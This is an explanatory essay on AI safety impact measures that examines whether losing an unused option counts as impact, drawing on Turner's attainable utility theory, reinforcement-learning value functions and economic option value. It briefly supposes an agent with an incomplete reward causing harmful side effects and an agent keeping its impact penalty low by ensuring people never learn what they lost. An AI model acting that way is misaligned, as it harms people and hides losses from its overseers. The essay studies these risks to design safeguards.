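# Should the loss of an option count as impact? The no-coulds rule and the value of keeping options open

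## What an impact measure is and where the no-coulds rule comes from

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an event or action matters. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep artificial agents from doing harm, want to use such rules to deter an agent from changing the world more than its task requires. Anyone who writes an impact measure has to decide how to treat lost options. An option is a course of action open to someone, whether or not they take it. Suppose a person is equally likely to host a meetup or go on a long bike ride, and a pandemic makes one of the two impossible. The person can still do the other, and might well have chosen it anyway. Has anything of value been lost?

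A reader raised this case in the comments on *Reframing Impact* (2019), a sequence of illustrated posts by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout. Turner had argued that the impact people feel from an event depends on what they expect to do, and hardly at all on the many other things they could do. The reader called this the "No 'coulds' rule" and suspected that it left no room for the value of having options. Turner's own wording is mostly in hand-lettered drawings. In one, a stick figure thinks about how it "could" be productive, and Turner's caption links felt impact to people's beliefs about the world and about their own future actions.

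### Why anyone wants to measure impact

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person or a program. Its goal is what it is trying to bring about, and utility is a number for how well an outcome serves that goal. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. Designers usually train an agent with a reward, which is a running score, and training shifts the policy towards whatever behaviour scores highest.

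A reward seldom covers everything its designers care about. Turner contrasts going to the store with going to the store and running over a potted plant. If the reward depends only on reaching the store, it gives the agent no reason to prefer the first plan, and the second may even score better if the plant stands on the shortest route. A much more capable agent with an equally incomplete goal could do a great deal of damage in the same way, without being designed to do harm.

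An impact measure tries to prevent harm without listing every harm to avoid. A complete list would come close to a complete account of human values, which nobody knows how to write. Instead, designers subtract a penalty for impact from the agent's reward, so that among several ways to do its job, the agent prefers one that disturbs little else. Turner presented this as a safeguard that might restrain a powerful agent whatever was wrong with its objective, and he thought few other proposed approaches had that potential.

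There are also more modest reasons to want an impact measure. Victoria Krakovna, who also works on impact measures, suggested on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a separate low-impact term could make a reward easier to interpret by showing which part is meant to limit impact, though she said she was not very certain of this. The post *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* adds a use during training, when a model does not yet pursue what its designers want and they cannot vouch for its safety. A penalty might keep the model from doing anything drastic in that period, even if the designers leave it out of the finished system.

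These uses all require the number to track something people care about. A penalty that was heavy on harmless changes and light on disasters would be worse than useless, so Turner began by asking why some things strike us as big deals.

### Impact as a change in what one can get

In *Deducing Impact*, Turner (2019) uses thought experiments in which readers imagine an event from several points of view and notice how much it seems to matter from each. He observes that a traffic jam matters a lot to a commuter who is running late but to almost no one else. Impact also depends on what people already expect. If we had grown up believing that the sun was about to explode, learning that it wouldn't would be momentous. Because we have always expected the sun to stay as it is, the same fact has no impact on us.

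Turner's theory, drawn from such cases, is that the impact of an event on someone is the change it makes in their ability to get what they want. He called that ability attainable utility, meaning how well an agent can expect to achieve a given goal from its current position. In the comments under *Attainable Utility Theory*, the post that presents the theory, he wrote that people feel an impact when they revise their estimate of how far they can achieve their goals. He gave the example of someone in a maze whose only goal is to reach a grey tile, and who then becomes unable to reach it. This is a huge setback, but it feels like one only if the person understands the maze well enough to realise what has happened.

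The theory replaces an older and more natural assumption, that impact is how much the world has changed. Discussions of side effects had often used broken vases as examples. Turner replied that jumbling up the stars in a forever inaccessible region would be an enormous physical change, but nobody would have reason to mind. He also listed events that leave nearly every object as it was but matter a great deal to the person concerned, including losing one's keys and being locked in a room. Both are losses of options, so it seems odd at first that Turner is associated with a rule against counting them.

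One commenter proposed the example of a taxi driver whose passenger announces a destination. The news determines everything the driver does for the next half hour, but one address is no better or worse than another. The commenter wanted to call that impact. Turner did not, because the driver's attainable utility stays the same, and to him it felt like merely learning something. On this account, a change of plan is not by itself an impact. If the bike ride would have been just as good as the meetup, the person sent off on the ride is in much the same position as the driver.

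Another commenter imagined learning that a distant planet had been vaporised. By our values, its inhabitants' joys and sufferings exactly cancelled out, so the loss makes the world no better or worse, and we could never have affected the planet. The commenter still found the news a big deal, and suggested that our feeling of impact is a rough proxy that contrived cases can trigger by mistake. Turner reported no such feeling. Further introspection cannot settle this kind of disagreement, and the evidence for the theory is similarly informal. Turner said that the intuitions had carried over to the 20 or so people to whom he had shown the first part of the sequence. He also conceded that some conclusions might hold only for people like him. His aim was to find an impact measure, and any general truths about human psychology would be a bonus.

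A third complaint was that the theory is hard to state without making it true by definition. Turner agreed that it was tautological, but said it was useful because its point, that we want an AI to leave us able to get what we want, was missing from almost all earlier writing on impact.

That reply is fair as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on the word "able". In ordinary speech a person is able to ride a bicycle whether or not they ever do, so an ability to get what one wants sounds like a fact about what one could do. Turner meant something narrower. He told one commenter that predictions of how he would actually act belonged in the account, and that he would discuss them two posts later. There he described a plan that falls through. The failure feels bad at first, but the impact vanishes once he thinks of an alternative that is nearly as good. In a technical note he added that the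 quantity people track seems to be a forecast based on their actual future behaviour, and that a calculation based on what they could do would be closer to the score of the best possible policy. The reader was referring to this claim when speaking of a rule against "coulds".

### Value impact and objective impact

A second part of the theory, which divides impact in two, also confused the reader. Turner introduced the division with an imaginary race of robots, the Pebblehoarders of the planet Pebblia, who care morally about collections of pebbles. One day all their pebbles turn into blocks of obsidian, which every Pebblehoarder knows to be worthless. The universe now seems empty to a robot named XYZ. A human who hears of this may be concerned for relations with the robots but has no stake in the pebbles themselves. When news arrives that people are being tortured on a faraway planet called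 Iniron, humans feel pulled to help, while XYZ is indifferent because no pebbles are at risk.

An asteroid striking the Earth, by contrast, is a big deal both to humans on Earth and to a visiting Pebblehoarder, since a robot that has been destroyed can no longer hoard pebbles. It would not matter to Pebblehoarders at home on Pebblia.

Turner therefore wrote impact as a sum of two terms. Value impact is what matters to agents with particular goals, as the fate of the pebbles does. Objective impact is what matters to agents with almost any goal, as being in the path of an asteroid does. One event can have both. A promotion has value impact if the person cares about the new position, and objective impact because it brings cash, which "can be used for lots of things".

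"Objective" is a slightly misleading word for this kind of impact, which does not depend on the agent's goals but does depend on the agent's location. For example, someone who finds $100 is better placed for almost any purpose, while the rest of the universe is unaffected. An agent that rates all outcomes as equally good is an exception, because it would have no reason to mind even the asteroid. Turner set such agents aside as contrived, reasoning that we are unlikely to meet or build one.

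The cash example poses a problem for the no-coulds rule. Money helps with almost any goal because it makes so many actions possible, most of which its owner will never take. If receiving money is the standard example of objective impact, then options seem to count toward impact after all.

### What the reader asked and what Turner answered

The reader first asked whether what vanishes when a second plan comes to mind is the negative impact of the first plan's failure, and Turner said yes. The reader then asked whether money is a type of attainable utility, since it is both a resource for getting other things and a value in itself, for example when it is an asset. If it is, the reader asked, wouldn't any form of value based on optionality violate the rule? (Optionality means having several options open, or the worth of having them.) The reader illustrated the question with the meetup and the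 bike ride, and guessed that losing one of the two would have some personal impact but no objective impact.

Turner replied, "Not quite." He said that being confined is objectively impactful and also has some narrow value impact, perhaps because one cannot see one's family. He added that getting rich is usually objectively impactful, and so is being unable to do many things because of a pandemic. The reader had also asked whether the objective impact of a badly paid job that does much good for clients might take personal value away from the worker. Turner explained that the two kinds of impact do not compete, because they are parts of a single total. In his example, Mary gets a raise and also learns that Bob likes her, and she is right to be pleased about both.

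The reader's last example, which went unanswered, was a sad person with three options, each with a probability and a value: mope and watch Netflix (0.90, worth 1), text an ex (0.06, worth −500) or work (0.04, worth 10). The reader asked whether it would be a big deal if one of these disappeared. Judging by these figures, that depends very much on which one, since losing the option to text the ex would be a relief.

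In his reply, Turner corrects the reader's guess about objective impact but does not address the rule. He also doesn't say whether money is a type of attainable utility. His definitions imply that it isn't, because attainable utility is how well placed an agent is to achieve a goal, and money is one of the things that can improve that position. More importantly, the reader used the pandemic only to remove one of two options, while Turner responded to the pandemic itself, which shuts people indoors and upsets many plans at once. Someone who holds firmly to the no-coulds rule can agree that such confinement is a big deal, because confined people can no longer do much of what they had expected to do. Someone who counts every open option will also agree, for a different reason. Turner's answer is therefore compatible with both ways of counting, and it doesn't settle whether losing a single option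 counts as impact when the person might never have used it.

### Three questions that the exchange runs together

Part of the difficulty is that "Is that impactful?" can be a question about feelings, about losses or about the design of machines.

Applied to feelings, the no-coulds rule is a psychological claim that people's sense of impact follows their expectations about their own conduct. It is false if people regularly mind losing options they never meant to use. At the end of the sequence, Turner gave 95% credence to the statement that his theory describes how people feel impacted.

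A person can lose something before they feel the loss. In Turner's maze, the way to the grey tile closes before the person works out what happened and feels the setback. Similarly, someone whose savings disappear while they are asleep is poorer before they wake. A person can also feel a loss where there was none, as when a plan collapses and its replacement turns out to be just as good. So even if the no-coulds rule correctly describes feeling, unused money or an untaken bike ride may still be worth something.

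Turner was less confident about what an AI should be penalised for. He gave 65% to the claim that some version of his own penalty solves the problem of side effects across a very wide class of real tasks, for agents below human level. If the penalty were copied directly from human feeling, an agent could keep its score low by making sure that people never found out what they had lost. Turner instead wanted an agent that stays able to do a range of different things while it does not know the true human goal it might eventually have to serve, as he told AXRP (2021). This design relies on "coulds", which his account of feeling seemed to rule out. The two positions are consistent because a person usually has some idea of what they will do next and can let the other options go without much regret, whereas an agent that does not know which goal it will have to serve cannot tell which of its options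 it will need.

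## Counting what an agent will do and counting what it could do

Turner restated the no-coulds rule in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. Researchers can score a situation by how well the agent will do from there, given how it actually behaves, or by how well it would do if it made the best possible choices. Turner claimed that people's feelings of impact follow the first score.

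### Two values and an error

Let s be the state an agent is in and π its policy. The agent collects a reward r at each step, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The on-policy value of s is the total that the agent can expect if it carries on as it is:

V^π(s) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, starting from s and following π

The optimal value is the highest total that any policy would bring:

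V*(s) = the largest V^π(s) over all policies π

V* is never lower than V^π, and the two are equal when the agent's own policy is already as good as any other.

Turner compares a possible future to a film strip that shows one state after another. An agent at a fork between a red room and a black room, neither of which has a way out, has two film strips ahead of it. If its goal gives it one point for every step in the black room and γ is 0.9, the better strip is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9, so V* at the fork is 9. But if this agent has a fixed habit of turning towards the red room, its V^π is 0. When the black room burns down, V* falls from 9 to 0, while V^π stays at 0. If the agent's goal rewarded the red room instead and it was already on its way there, neither number would change.

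A learning agent usually knows neither value exactly and works with an estimate, V. After each step it can check the estimate against what has just happened, using a quantity called the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is what the agent expected before the step, r is the reward it has just received, and V(s′) is what it expects from the new state s′. A positive error means things are going better than the agent expected, and a negative error means they are going worse.

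In a technical note, Turner placed actual attainable utility near V^π and the "could" calculation near V*. He added that "felt impact corresponds to TD error" and treated the forecasting as a black box. People are part of the world they forecast, so they must also forecast their own decisions, and nobody knows how to formalise that kind of reasoning.

The formula fits his maze well. Suppose reaching the grey tile is worth 1, the walker puts the chance of getting there at 0.9, and we ignore discounting. If the way to the tile closes without the walker realising, their estimate stays at 0.9 and the error is zero. When they work out what has happened, the estimate drops to 0 and the error is −0.9.

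It also follows that a loss someone fully expected should bring no jolt. V^π(s) is by definition the average of r + γV^π(s′), so if the estimate is accurate, the errors average out to zero over time, and an error occurs only when something unexpected happens. Turner relied on this in an example about a bank robbery, in which the robber does not lower his estimate of how well the bank's clients can do as he walks in. When a commenter was puzzled by this, Turner explained that he had imagined a robber who could predict the clients fairly accurately and had therefore taken the robbery into account beforehand.

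When the taxi driver learns an address, the TD error is zero because V is the same before and after the news. The commenter who proposed this case also objected that "how well we can get what we want" assumes a single scale. People who say "this is my life now" may mean a change that is neither better nor worse. TD error is a single signed number, so it can't represent such a change. Turner agreed that one could study how much people's plans change, but that was not his subject.

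The same commenter doubted that a doomsday cult would celebrate when the predicted day passed without incident, and thought the members would more likely ask "what now?" Yet if they had really expected to have no future, their prediction error should be large and positive. Perhaps they are bewildered because they have made no plans for the days that follow, and so cannot yet predict how well those days will go. That explanation fits Turner's view, since an on-policy prediction requires some idea of what one will do.

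### Taking the best of the possibilities

Turner's note appears in *The Gears of Impact*. Two posts later in the sequence, he recalled that post as showing that the attainable utility calculation "roughly takes the best of different possibilities". This sounds much more like V* than V^π. In the notes that describe people's attainable utility as an on-policy prediction, he also states that attainable utility in reinforcement learning is V*. In the appendix to the later post, he defines an "attainable utility landscape", which covers every possible goal, as a set of optimal value functions.

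For an agent that reliably does the best thing available, forecasting what it will do and surveying what it could do give the same number, because it expects to take its best option. One commenter asked Turner how expected utility and attainable utility were related, and remarked that they should be pretty close for someone who expects to maximise.

Most people aren't like that, but Turner's description of the calculation also allows for them. He describes someone who works through the possibilities, discarding one after another, to find the best plan they can. People normally expect to follow the plan they settle on, so if they tend to carry out their plans, the best option they have considered is a reasonable forecast of what they will do. Its value may still be far below V*, because nobody considers more than a few of the things they could do.

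An agent can also take the best of its present options while being realistic about its later behaviour. It would then score a state as follows:

value of s = the highest expected r + γV^π(s′) among the actions open to it now

The agent chooses freely at the current step and expects to behave as usual afterward. Someone deciding whether to join a gym might reason this way, assuming that after January they will go about twice a month. A standard reinforcement learning method uses this calculation repeatedly. The agent changes its policy to take the better action, computes the new V^π and repeats. In a small, fully known environment, the method ends at V*. Turner doesn't set out this reading, but it would make both of his remarks true, and "roughly" suggests that he didn't mean the best action at every step.

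His own example of a plan that falls through involves someone who hasn't thought of all their alternatives. Suppose a concert would have been worth 10 to a person, and the only alternative they can think of is an evening at home, worth 2. When the band cancels, their estimate falls from 10 to 2, an error of −8. Then they remember that a friend had invited them to dinner, which would be worth 9. Their estimate rises to 9, an error of +7, and most of the disappointment disappears.

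Between the second estimate and the third, the person merely thought of the invitation, which had been there all along, and nothing in the world changed. Artificial agents can revise their estimates in a similar way. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) mentions simulation-based planning as one method for learning value functions, in which an agent updates its estimates from hypothetical experience.

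This example suggests that options we haven't thought of do nothing to soften a loss, which is a weaker claim than the no-coulds rule. If people felt impact according to everything they could do, the dinner would have counted from the start, and the cancellation would have felt like a loss of 1 instead of causing temporary misery. Once the dinner comes to mind, the person could go and expects to go, so both ways of counting give 9. To tell them apart, we need an option that someone is aware of and rates highly but does not expect to take.

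### An evening with three options

The reader's sad person has an option of this kind. To get the on-policy value of the evening, we multiply each option's probability by its worth and add up the results for Netflix, texting the ex and work:

V^π = 0.90 × 1 + 0.06 × (−500) + 0.04 × 10 = −28.7

The best option is to work, so V* is 10. Both numbers describe the same person on the same evening, and nearly all of the gap between them comes from the small chance that the person does something very unwise.

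If an option disappears, V* is easy to update because we only need to find the best remaining option. To update V^π, we also need to know what the person does instead. The simplest assumption is that the remaining options keep their old proportions, so we multiply their probabilities by the same factor to make them add up to 1 again.

| What disappears | What the person then does | V^π | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
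| Nothing | As before | −28.7 | 10 |
| Texting | Netflix or work, in the old proportion | 1.4 | 10 |
| Work | Netflix or texting, in the old proportion | −30.3 | 1 |
| Netflix | Texting or work, in the old proportion | −296 | 10 |
| Netflix | Work in place of Netflix, with texting as likely as before | −20.6 | 10 |

Losing the option to text is worth about 30 points by the on-policy count and nothing by the count of the best the person could do. Suppose that earlier in the day the person could delete the ex's number. They would delete it at once if they forecast their own behaviour, but would see no point if they looked only at the best they could do, because they could always choose not to text.

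The two counts differ in the other direction when the person loses the option to work. V* falls by 9, from 10 to 1, but V^π falls by only about 1.6, because the person was unlikely to work anyway. If their chance of working had been zero, V^π would not have changed however valuable the work was, which is the no-coulds rule in its strictest form.

When the other options keep their proportions, a short formula gives the effect of losing an option with probability p and worth u:

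change in V^π = p/(1 − p) × (V^π − u)

Losing an option makes the person's average evening worse only if the option was better than that average, and the more likely they were to choose it, the larger the drop. If the option was worse than average, losing it improves the average. Measured by V*, the value of the best available option, a loss can never benefit the person, because the best of a shorter list cannot beat the best of a longer one.

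The effect of losing Netflix is harder to determine because it depends on where Netflix's probability goes, even though the original probabilities are the same in each case. If texting and work keep their proportions, the person now texts the ex six times out of ten, and V^π falls to −296. If the time goes to work instead, V^π improves to −20.6. When the probability is split between work and texting, the person comes out ahead only if more than 98% of it goes to work. The person might also do something that isn't on the list, such as going to bed.

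Besides the original forecast, the no-coulds rule requires a prediction of what the person would do after losing Netflix, which depends on why they were watching it. Someone who watches it to avoid work will find another way to avoid work, while someone who watches it to keep their mind off the ex may well contact the ex. Turner's account assumes that people have reasonable beliefs about what they would do. That seems fair for a cancelled concert, but less so for an evening when people may act in ways they didn't expect.

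The two counts also imply different feelings on evenings when nothing disappears. Suppose the person watches Netflix and goes to bed without texting anyone. The evening ends 29.7 points better than expected when measured against V^π, but 9 points short of what they could have had when measured against V*. Someone who compared every evening with V* would never do better than expected and would fall short by 38.7 points on average, which is the gap between the two values. Turner's theory therefore implies relief, while the alternative implies regret. People are surely capable of both, perhaps on the same evening, and we can't tell from the arithmetic which is more typical.

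The reader gave the meetup and the bike ride equal chances. If they are equally good, losing one changes neither V^π nor V*. If the meetup is worth 10 and the ride 6, losing the meetup lowers V* by 4 and V^π by 2, while losing the ride leaves V* unchanged and raises V^π by 2. This increase is odd, because a person who knew the meetup was better would be unlikely to choose between them at random. The equal chances more likely represent a decision that the person is putting off until they know the weather. In that case, having both plans has extra value, called option value, which a fixed probability for each plan leaves out.

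### What "could" means when a choice is predictable

V* requires a list of the things an agent could do. In reinforcement learning, the designers fix a set of actions for each state, and V* covers all of them, including actions that the trained agent never chooses. Nobody supplies such a list for people. If a person's behaviour is predictable, the list may even seem to have only one entry, since the other actions are certain not to happen.

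Anna Salamon, who has written about decision theory on the website LessWrong, raised this difficulty for what she called could/would/should agents. Such an agent considers several actions, estimates what would follow from each, and performs the one with the highest expected payoff. She counted humans, some animals and some computer programs as agents of this kind. If an agent is certain to take one action, asking what would happen if it took another is asking about an impossible world. The agent has to interpret the question in a way that fits its other beliefs and doesn't imply that the laws of physics would have broken down.

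Several readers replied that the agent doesn't know what it will do until it has finished deciding. One gave the example of a program that chooses among −1, 0 and 10 to make some function as large as possible. The program can calculate a predicted result for each number and pick the best, so it compares all three even though the outcome was fixed from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explains "could" similarly. Before a planner settles on what to do, it marks an outcome as reachable if its search finds a series of actions that leads there. The search is the same even if an onlooker can predict the choice. Another reader warned that the idea is hard to make precise, because there is no settled theory of how to reason about something impossible before working out that it is impossible.

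This sense of "could" does not always match the one in V*. A chess program might use only fixed rules that assign a move to each position, without comparing alternatives. It does no search that would mark other moves as reachable, but the rules of chess still allow those moves, and V* takes them into account. One of Salamon's critics thought people are mostly like this program, acting on rules of thumb and inventing a comparison of their options afterwards. If that is right, a careful survey of a person's options would reveal little about how they feel when they lose one.

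Yudkowsky also noted that an agent must not yet know which action is best while it deliberates, and that not knowing which action it will take is no substitute. If an agent simply did whatever it predicted it would do, someone could tell it "I know you'll shoot yourself", and it might believe this and do it. Another commenter compared such an agent to a calculator that answers 2 + 2 with whatever it is going to answer for 2 + 2, so that any output would be correct.

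That is a problem for Turner's suggestion that people plausibly use attainable utility to make decisions. If attainable utility were only a forecast of one's own conduct, it could not guide a choice, because any choice would confirm its own forecast. To decide, a person has to compare things they could do, even if their feelings afterwards depend on what they expected to do.

Philosophers draw a similar line between predicting and deciding. According to *Prediction and Decision* (2026), a person can ask whether they will lose, as they could ask about anybody, and answer from evidence that makes losing likely. They can also ask the practical question of whether to lose, which has its own set of reasons and which they settle by making a decision. The sad person's 0.04 chance of working answers the first kind of question. It sums up their record, as a flatmate might, and gives them no reason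 to stay on the sofa. Losing the chance to work makes the flatmate's forecast only slightly worse, but it takes the option away from a person who was just then making up their mind to work.

In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) compares falling out of a helicopter with reaching a junction on a hike to explain what makes an action one that someone could take. People who fall out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever they want or believe, but whether they turn left or right at a junction depends on their beliefs and desires and on how these lead to a decision. This is true even if their choice is predictable. Schwarz points out that researchers in artificial intelligence use decision theory for machines whose actions they can predict from the machine's internal design and its inputs.

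On his definition, a decision is available to an agent if some possible variation in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. The agent can do something if an available decision would bring it about. He includes decisions in the definition to rule out cases such as believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Some change in a person's mental state would give them that belief, but they can't adopt it just by deciding to.

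This separates an option that someone doesn't take from one that they have lost. A person who never goes out in the evening still could, because they would if their wishes were different. If somebody locks them in, they can't go out whatever they wish. V* may then fall, even if V^π doesn't. The boundary is vague in places. Schwarz asks whether wanting to touch a spider counts as a possible variation in the desires of someone with severe arachnophobia, and leaves the question open. A very low mood might resemble a phobia. If the sad person really can't work tonight, then V* was already 1 and taking the work away doesn't lower it. But they do work on one evening in 25, so they must sometimes be able to.

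People can also be wrong about what they can do. Schwarz imagines an agent who believes her options are A and B when they are in fact A and C, and both B and C are better than A. Decision theory should not tell her to do C, which she doesn't know about, or B, which she can't do. Turner wrote that attainable utility depends on what the agent believes, not necessarily on what really could or will happen.

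How we describe an option also matters. In another of Schwarz's examples, a walker finds a blueberry but can't rule out that it is a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" is a true description of something the walker can do, but the choice shouldn't be based on it because it leaves out the risk of poisoning. The same problem arises for V* with lottery tickets. One of the tickets on the counter may be the winner, so a customer could, in a sense, buy the winning ticket. If we counted that as an option, everyone in the shop would be able to win a fortune, and closing the counter would cost each of them millions. A sensible V* has to take the best of the options as the agent can tell them apart, which here means buying some ticket or none.

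Schwarz proposes three conditions for a proper list of options, defending them as intuitive without claiming to prove them. The agent must be able to bring about everything on the list, which excludes "lift off into the sky". The list must cover every act the agent can perform. It must also leave out any option that another option already implies, so someone who can raise their left hand or their right hand does not have a third option of raising a hand. This last condition hardly matters for V*, which usually depends only on the best option, but it matters a great deal for measuring freedom by the number of options a person has.

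Even with a proper list, the worth of an untaken option is hard to judge. Schwarz describes a person who receives a reward for closing their eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them on purpose, so they sensibly decide to keep them open. If their eyes do close, it will probably be by accident, so closing them appears to have a high expected payoff, but that payoff comes from circumstances they cannot choose. The sad person's 10 for work may have a similar flaw if it comes from the few evenings when they felt well enough to work. Reinforcement learning faces a related difficulty in off-policy learning, where an agent has to judge one way of behaving from experience it gathered while behaving in another. Such estimates can vary a lot from one sample to the next, and *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* cites a series of attempts to reduce that variance. A forecast of what someone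 usually does can draw on everything they have done so far, but the worth of what they could do depends on the actions they have the least experience with.

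## Money and spare options as means

The simplest way to value a set of options is to find the best one and ignore the others. The evening that could go to a concert worth 10 or a dinner worth 9 is then worth 10. Economists call this figure the indirect utility of the set, because the set has no value apart from what someone will get out of it:

value of a set = the highest u(x) of any option x in the set

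By this rule, losing any option except the best makes people no worse off, as long as they know what each option is worth to them and choose the best. Spare options then have no value, so the no-coulds rule can leave them out without harm. But they can have value when people don't yet know which option will turn out best.

### A hike or a museum

Suppose a hike tomorrow is worth 10 in sun and 0 in rain, a museum visit is worth 6 either way, and the chance of sun is 0.5. Someone who has to commit tonight should choose the museum, since the hike is worth only 5 on average. Someone who can wait until morning will hike if it is sunny and go to the museum if it rains:

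value of keeping both open = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

The museum alone is worth 6, so if a landslide closes the trail tonight, the person loses 2. If the trail closes tomorrow morning instead, they lose nothing if it is already raining and 4 if it is sunny. Tonight's loss is the average of those two losses.

The extra 2 is the option value, which is the gain from choosing after learning the weather instead of before. It is largest when the choice is hardest to make in advance. If the chance of sun is 0.6, committing to the hike tonight is as good as committing to the museum, and keeping both open adds 2.4. If either sun or rain is nearly certain, keeping both open adds almost nothing.

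The option value also depends on how much the person will learn. Suppose that in the morning they have only a forecast that is right 80% of the time. If it predicts good weather, the hike is worth 8 on average, so they hike; otherwise they go to the museum. Keeping both options open is then worth 7. If the forecast is right less than 60% of the time, they should go to the museum whatever it predicts, so keeping the hike as a spare option adds nothing.

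An on-policy value counts only what the agent will actually do, so whether it reflects the loss of the hike depends on how the person would have chosen.

| What the person does | V^π with both options | V^π without the hike | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikes in sun, visits the museum in rain | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Visits the museum in any weather | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin without checking the weather | 5.5 | 6 | +0.5 |

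The optimal value is 8 in every row and falls to 6 when the trail closes. The on-policy value falls by 2 only for the person who checks the weather. The coin-tosser is just as likely to hike, but closing the trail helps them slightly, because half of their hikes would have been in the rain.

Option value does not break the no-coulds rule, provided the person would use the option in some circumstances they consider possible. The reader who questioned Turner suspected that any value based on optionality would break the rule, but "I'll hike if it's sunny" is a statement about what a person expects to do, even though it is conditional. The rule excludes only options that the person would not use in any circumstances they consider possible.

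Turner identified felt impact with the change in a person's own estimate, so the impact of the landslide depends on what the person already knows when they hear about it. Their estimate starts at 8. If the landslide closes the trail first, the estimate drops to 6 and the weather no longer matters. If rain comes first, it lowers the estimate to 6 and the landslide changes nothing. If the sun comes out first, the estimate rises to 10 before the landslide lowers it to 6. The person ends up at the museum in every case, but the landslide accounts for a loss of 2, 0 or 4.

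### Uncertainty about one's own tastes

People may be as unsure about what they will want as they are about the weather, and their wants are harder to check. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew attention to this uncertainty in the 1960s, and Kreps (1979) gave it a precise form in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*.

Kreps considered someone who chooses between sets of options now and picks a single item from the chosen set later, much as a diner books a restaurant for next week. He assumed that a set is at least as good as any smaller set inside it. He did not assume the indirect utility rule, under which a combined menu is exactly as good as the better of its two parts. A diner might prefer a restaurant that serves both curry and soup to one that serves only curry, and also to one that serves only soup. Kreps showed how to represent such a diner as someone who is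 uncertain about their future tastes. Each possible taste s gets a weight p(s):

value of a menu = the sum, over every s, of p(s) × the highest u(x, s) of any x on the menu

The hike and the museum fit this formula if s stands for the weather.

The formula can't explain a diner who sees no point in adding soup to a menu with only curry, but would pay extra for soup once the menu also has fish. If adding soup to curry adds no value, then soup is never the better of the two, whatever the diner's tastes turn out to be, so it can't improve a longer menu that includes curry.

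In Kreps's model, several different lists of possible tastes may explain the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, obtained a single list by letting the person choose from a richer set of things, including lotteries. According to *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?* (2012), a survey of this literature, the size of the list can measure how uncertain the person is about what they will later want.

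The diner doesn't need to be able to write the list down. Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies, in which people keep options open for things they cannot name, and Nehring (1999) also traced the preference for flexibility to such contingencies. This makes the no-coulds rule harder to apply. People who keep a spare room "just in case" can't forecast how they will use it. At best they can roughly estimate the chance that they will want it for some reason, and if an on-policy value leaves out that estimate, the room will count as worthless.

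Kreps's theorem is about behaviour, so it does not show that the diner is really uncertain. Someone who simply enjoyed having a choice might make the same bookings.

### A dam and a valley

If the landslide closes the trail for a day, the hiker can go next weekend. Other losses are permanent, and economists first worked out the value of avoiding them when studying land use. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher (in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*) and the French economist Claude Henry studied projects that would permanently destroy a natural area before anyone knew what it was worth.

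*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the problem in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a planner can leave the land alone or develop it. Development in the first period is permanent. At the start of the second period, the planner learns how much preservation and development will be worth from then on.

Imagine a dam that would bring in 7 in each period. The valley it would flood is worth 5 in the first period if the planner leaves it alone. In the second period it will turn out to be worth either 12 or 0, with equal chances, perhaps depending on whether a rare plant has a medical use. The planner could compare three totals:

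build now: 7 + 7 = 14

leave the valley for now, but settle today what to do later: 5 + 7 = 12

leave the valley for now, and decide after learning what it is worth: 5 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 7 = 14.5

The planner gets the total of 12 by replacing the valley's uncertain value with its average, 6. Because this is less than the dam's 7, the planner intends to flood the valley in the second period anyway, so building now looks better. A planner who expects to learn something before deciding should wait. Waiting gives up 2 in the first period, but the freedom to decide later is worth 2.5, the difference between 14.5 and 12. Fisher remarks that using averages may seem irrational, but that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done it.

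Arrow and Fisher called this difference quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older idea of option value that depended on people's dislike of risk and could be positive or negative. Quasi-option value needs no dislike of risk, and it is never negative. In general it is

the average value of whichever option turns out best − the value of the option that is best on average

The 2 in the hike example is the same quantity. It can't be negative, because someone who learns more can always ignore the news and carry out the original plan.

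In a discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, names three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. The dam example shows why they matter. If the planner could remove the dam at no cost, building now and reconsidering later would bring in 7 + 9.5 = 16.5, so there would be no reason to wait. If nobody was going to find out about the plant, waiting would bring in only 12. The OECD also points out that people can't always recover what they spend. The owners of a fishing fleet, for instance, can't easily put their boats to another use. Irreversibility therefore doesn't always favour nature over construction, since an expensive conservation scheme may be just as hard to undo.

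The 2.5 measures only how much learning improves the plan of leaving the valley alone. The planner had a better fixed plan, which was to build, so learning raises the best achievable total by just 0.5, from 14 to 14.5. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value in this sense differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. He added that some of the standard conclusions need to change when the planner can develop the land gradually instead of all at once.

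### When losing an option helps

So far, nobody has been worse off for having an extra option, because they could always ignore it. The sad person who might text an ex is an exception, since the option does harm if they use it. In 2001, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described a cost that arises even if the person resists. They gave each option x an ordinary worth u(x) and a degree of temptation v(x):

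value of a menu = the highest u(x) + v(x) on it − the highest v(x) on it

Suppose the person can work, which is worth 10 and has no temptation, or watch Netflix, which is worth 1 and has a temptation of 6. Working has the higher sum of worth and temptation, 10 against 7, so the person works. But resisting Netflix takes away 6, which leaves the evening worth 4. If their internet connection fails, the evening is worth 10, so they gain 6 from losing an option they would not have used. If the temptation were 12, they would give in and the evening would be worth 1, so a failed connection would gain them 9.

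The evening on which the person resists Netflix is a problem for both ways of counting. The person works whether or not Netflix is available, so the forecast of their actions is the same, and so is the best thing they could do. Netflix would change either count only if the reward included the effort of resisting as well as the work.

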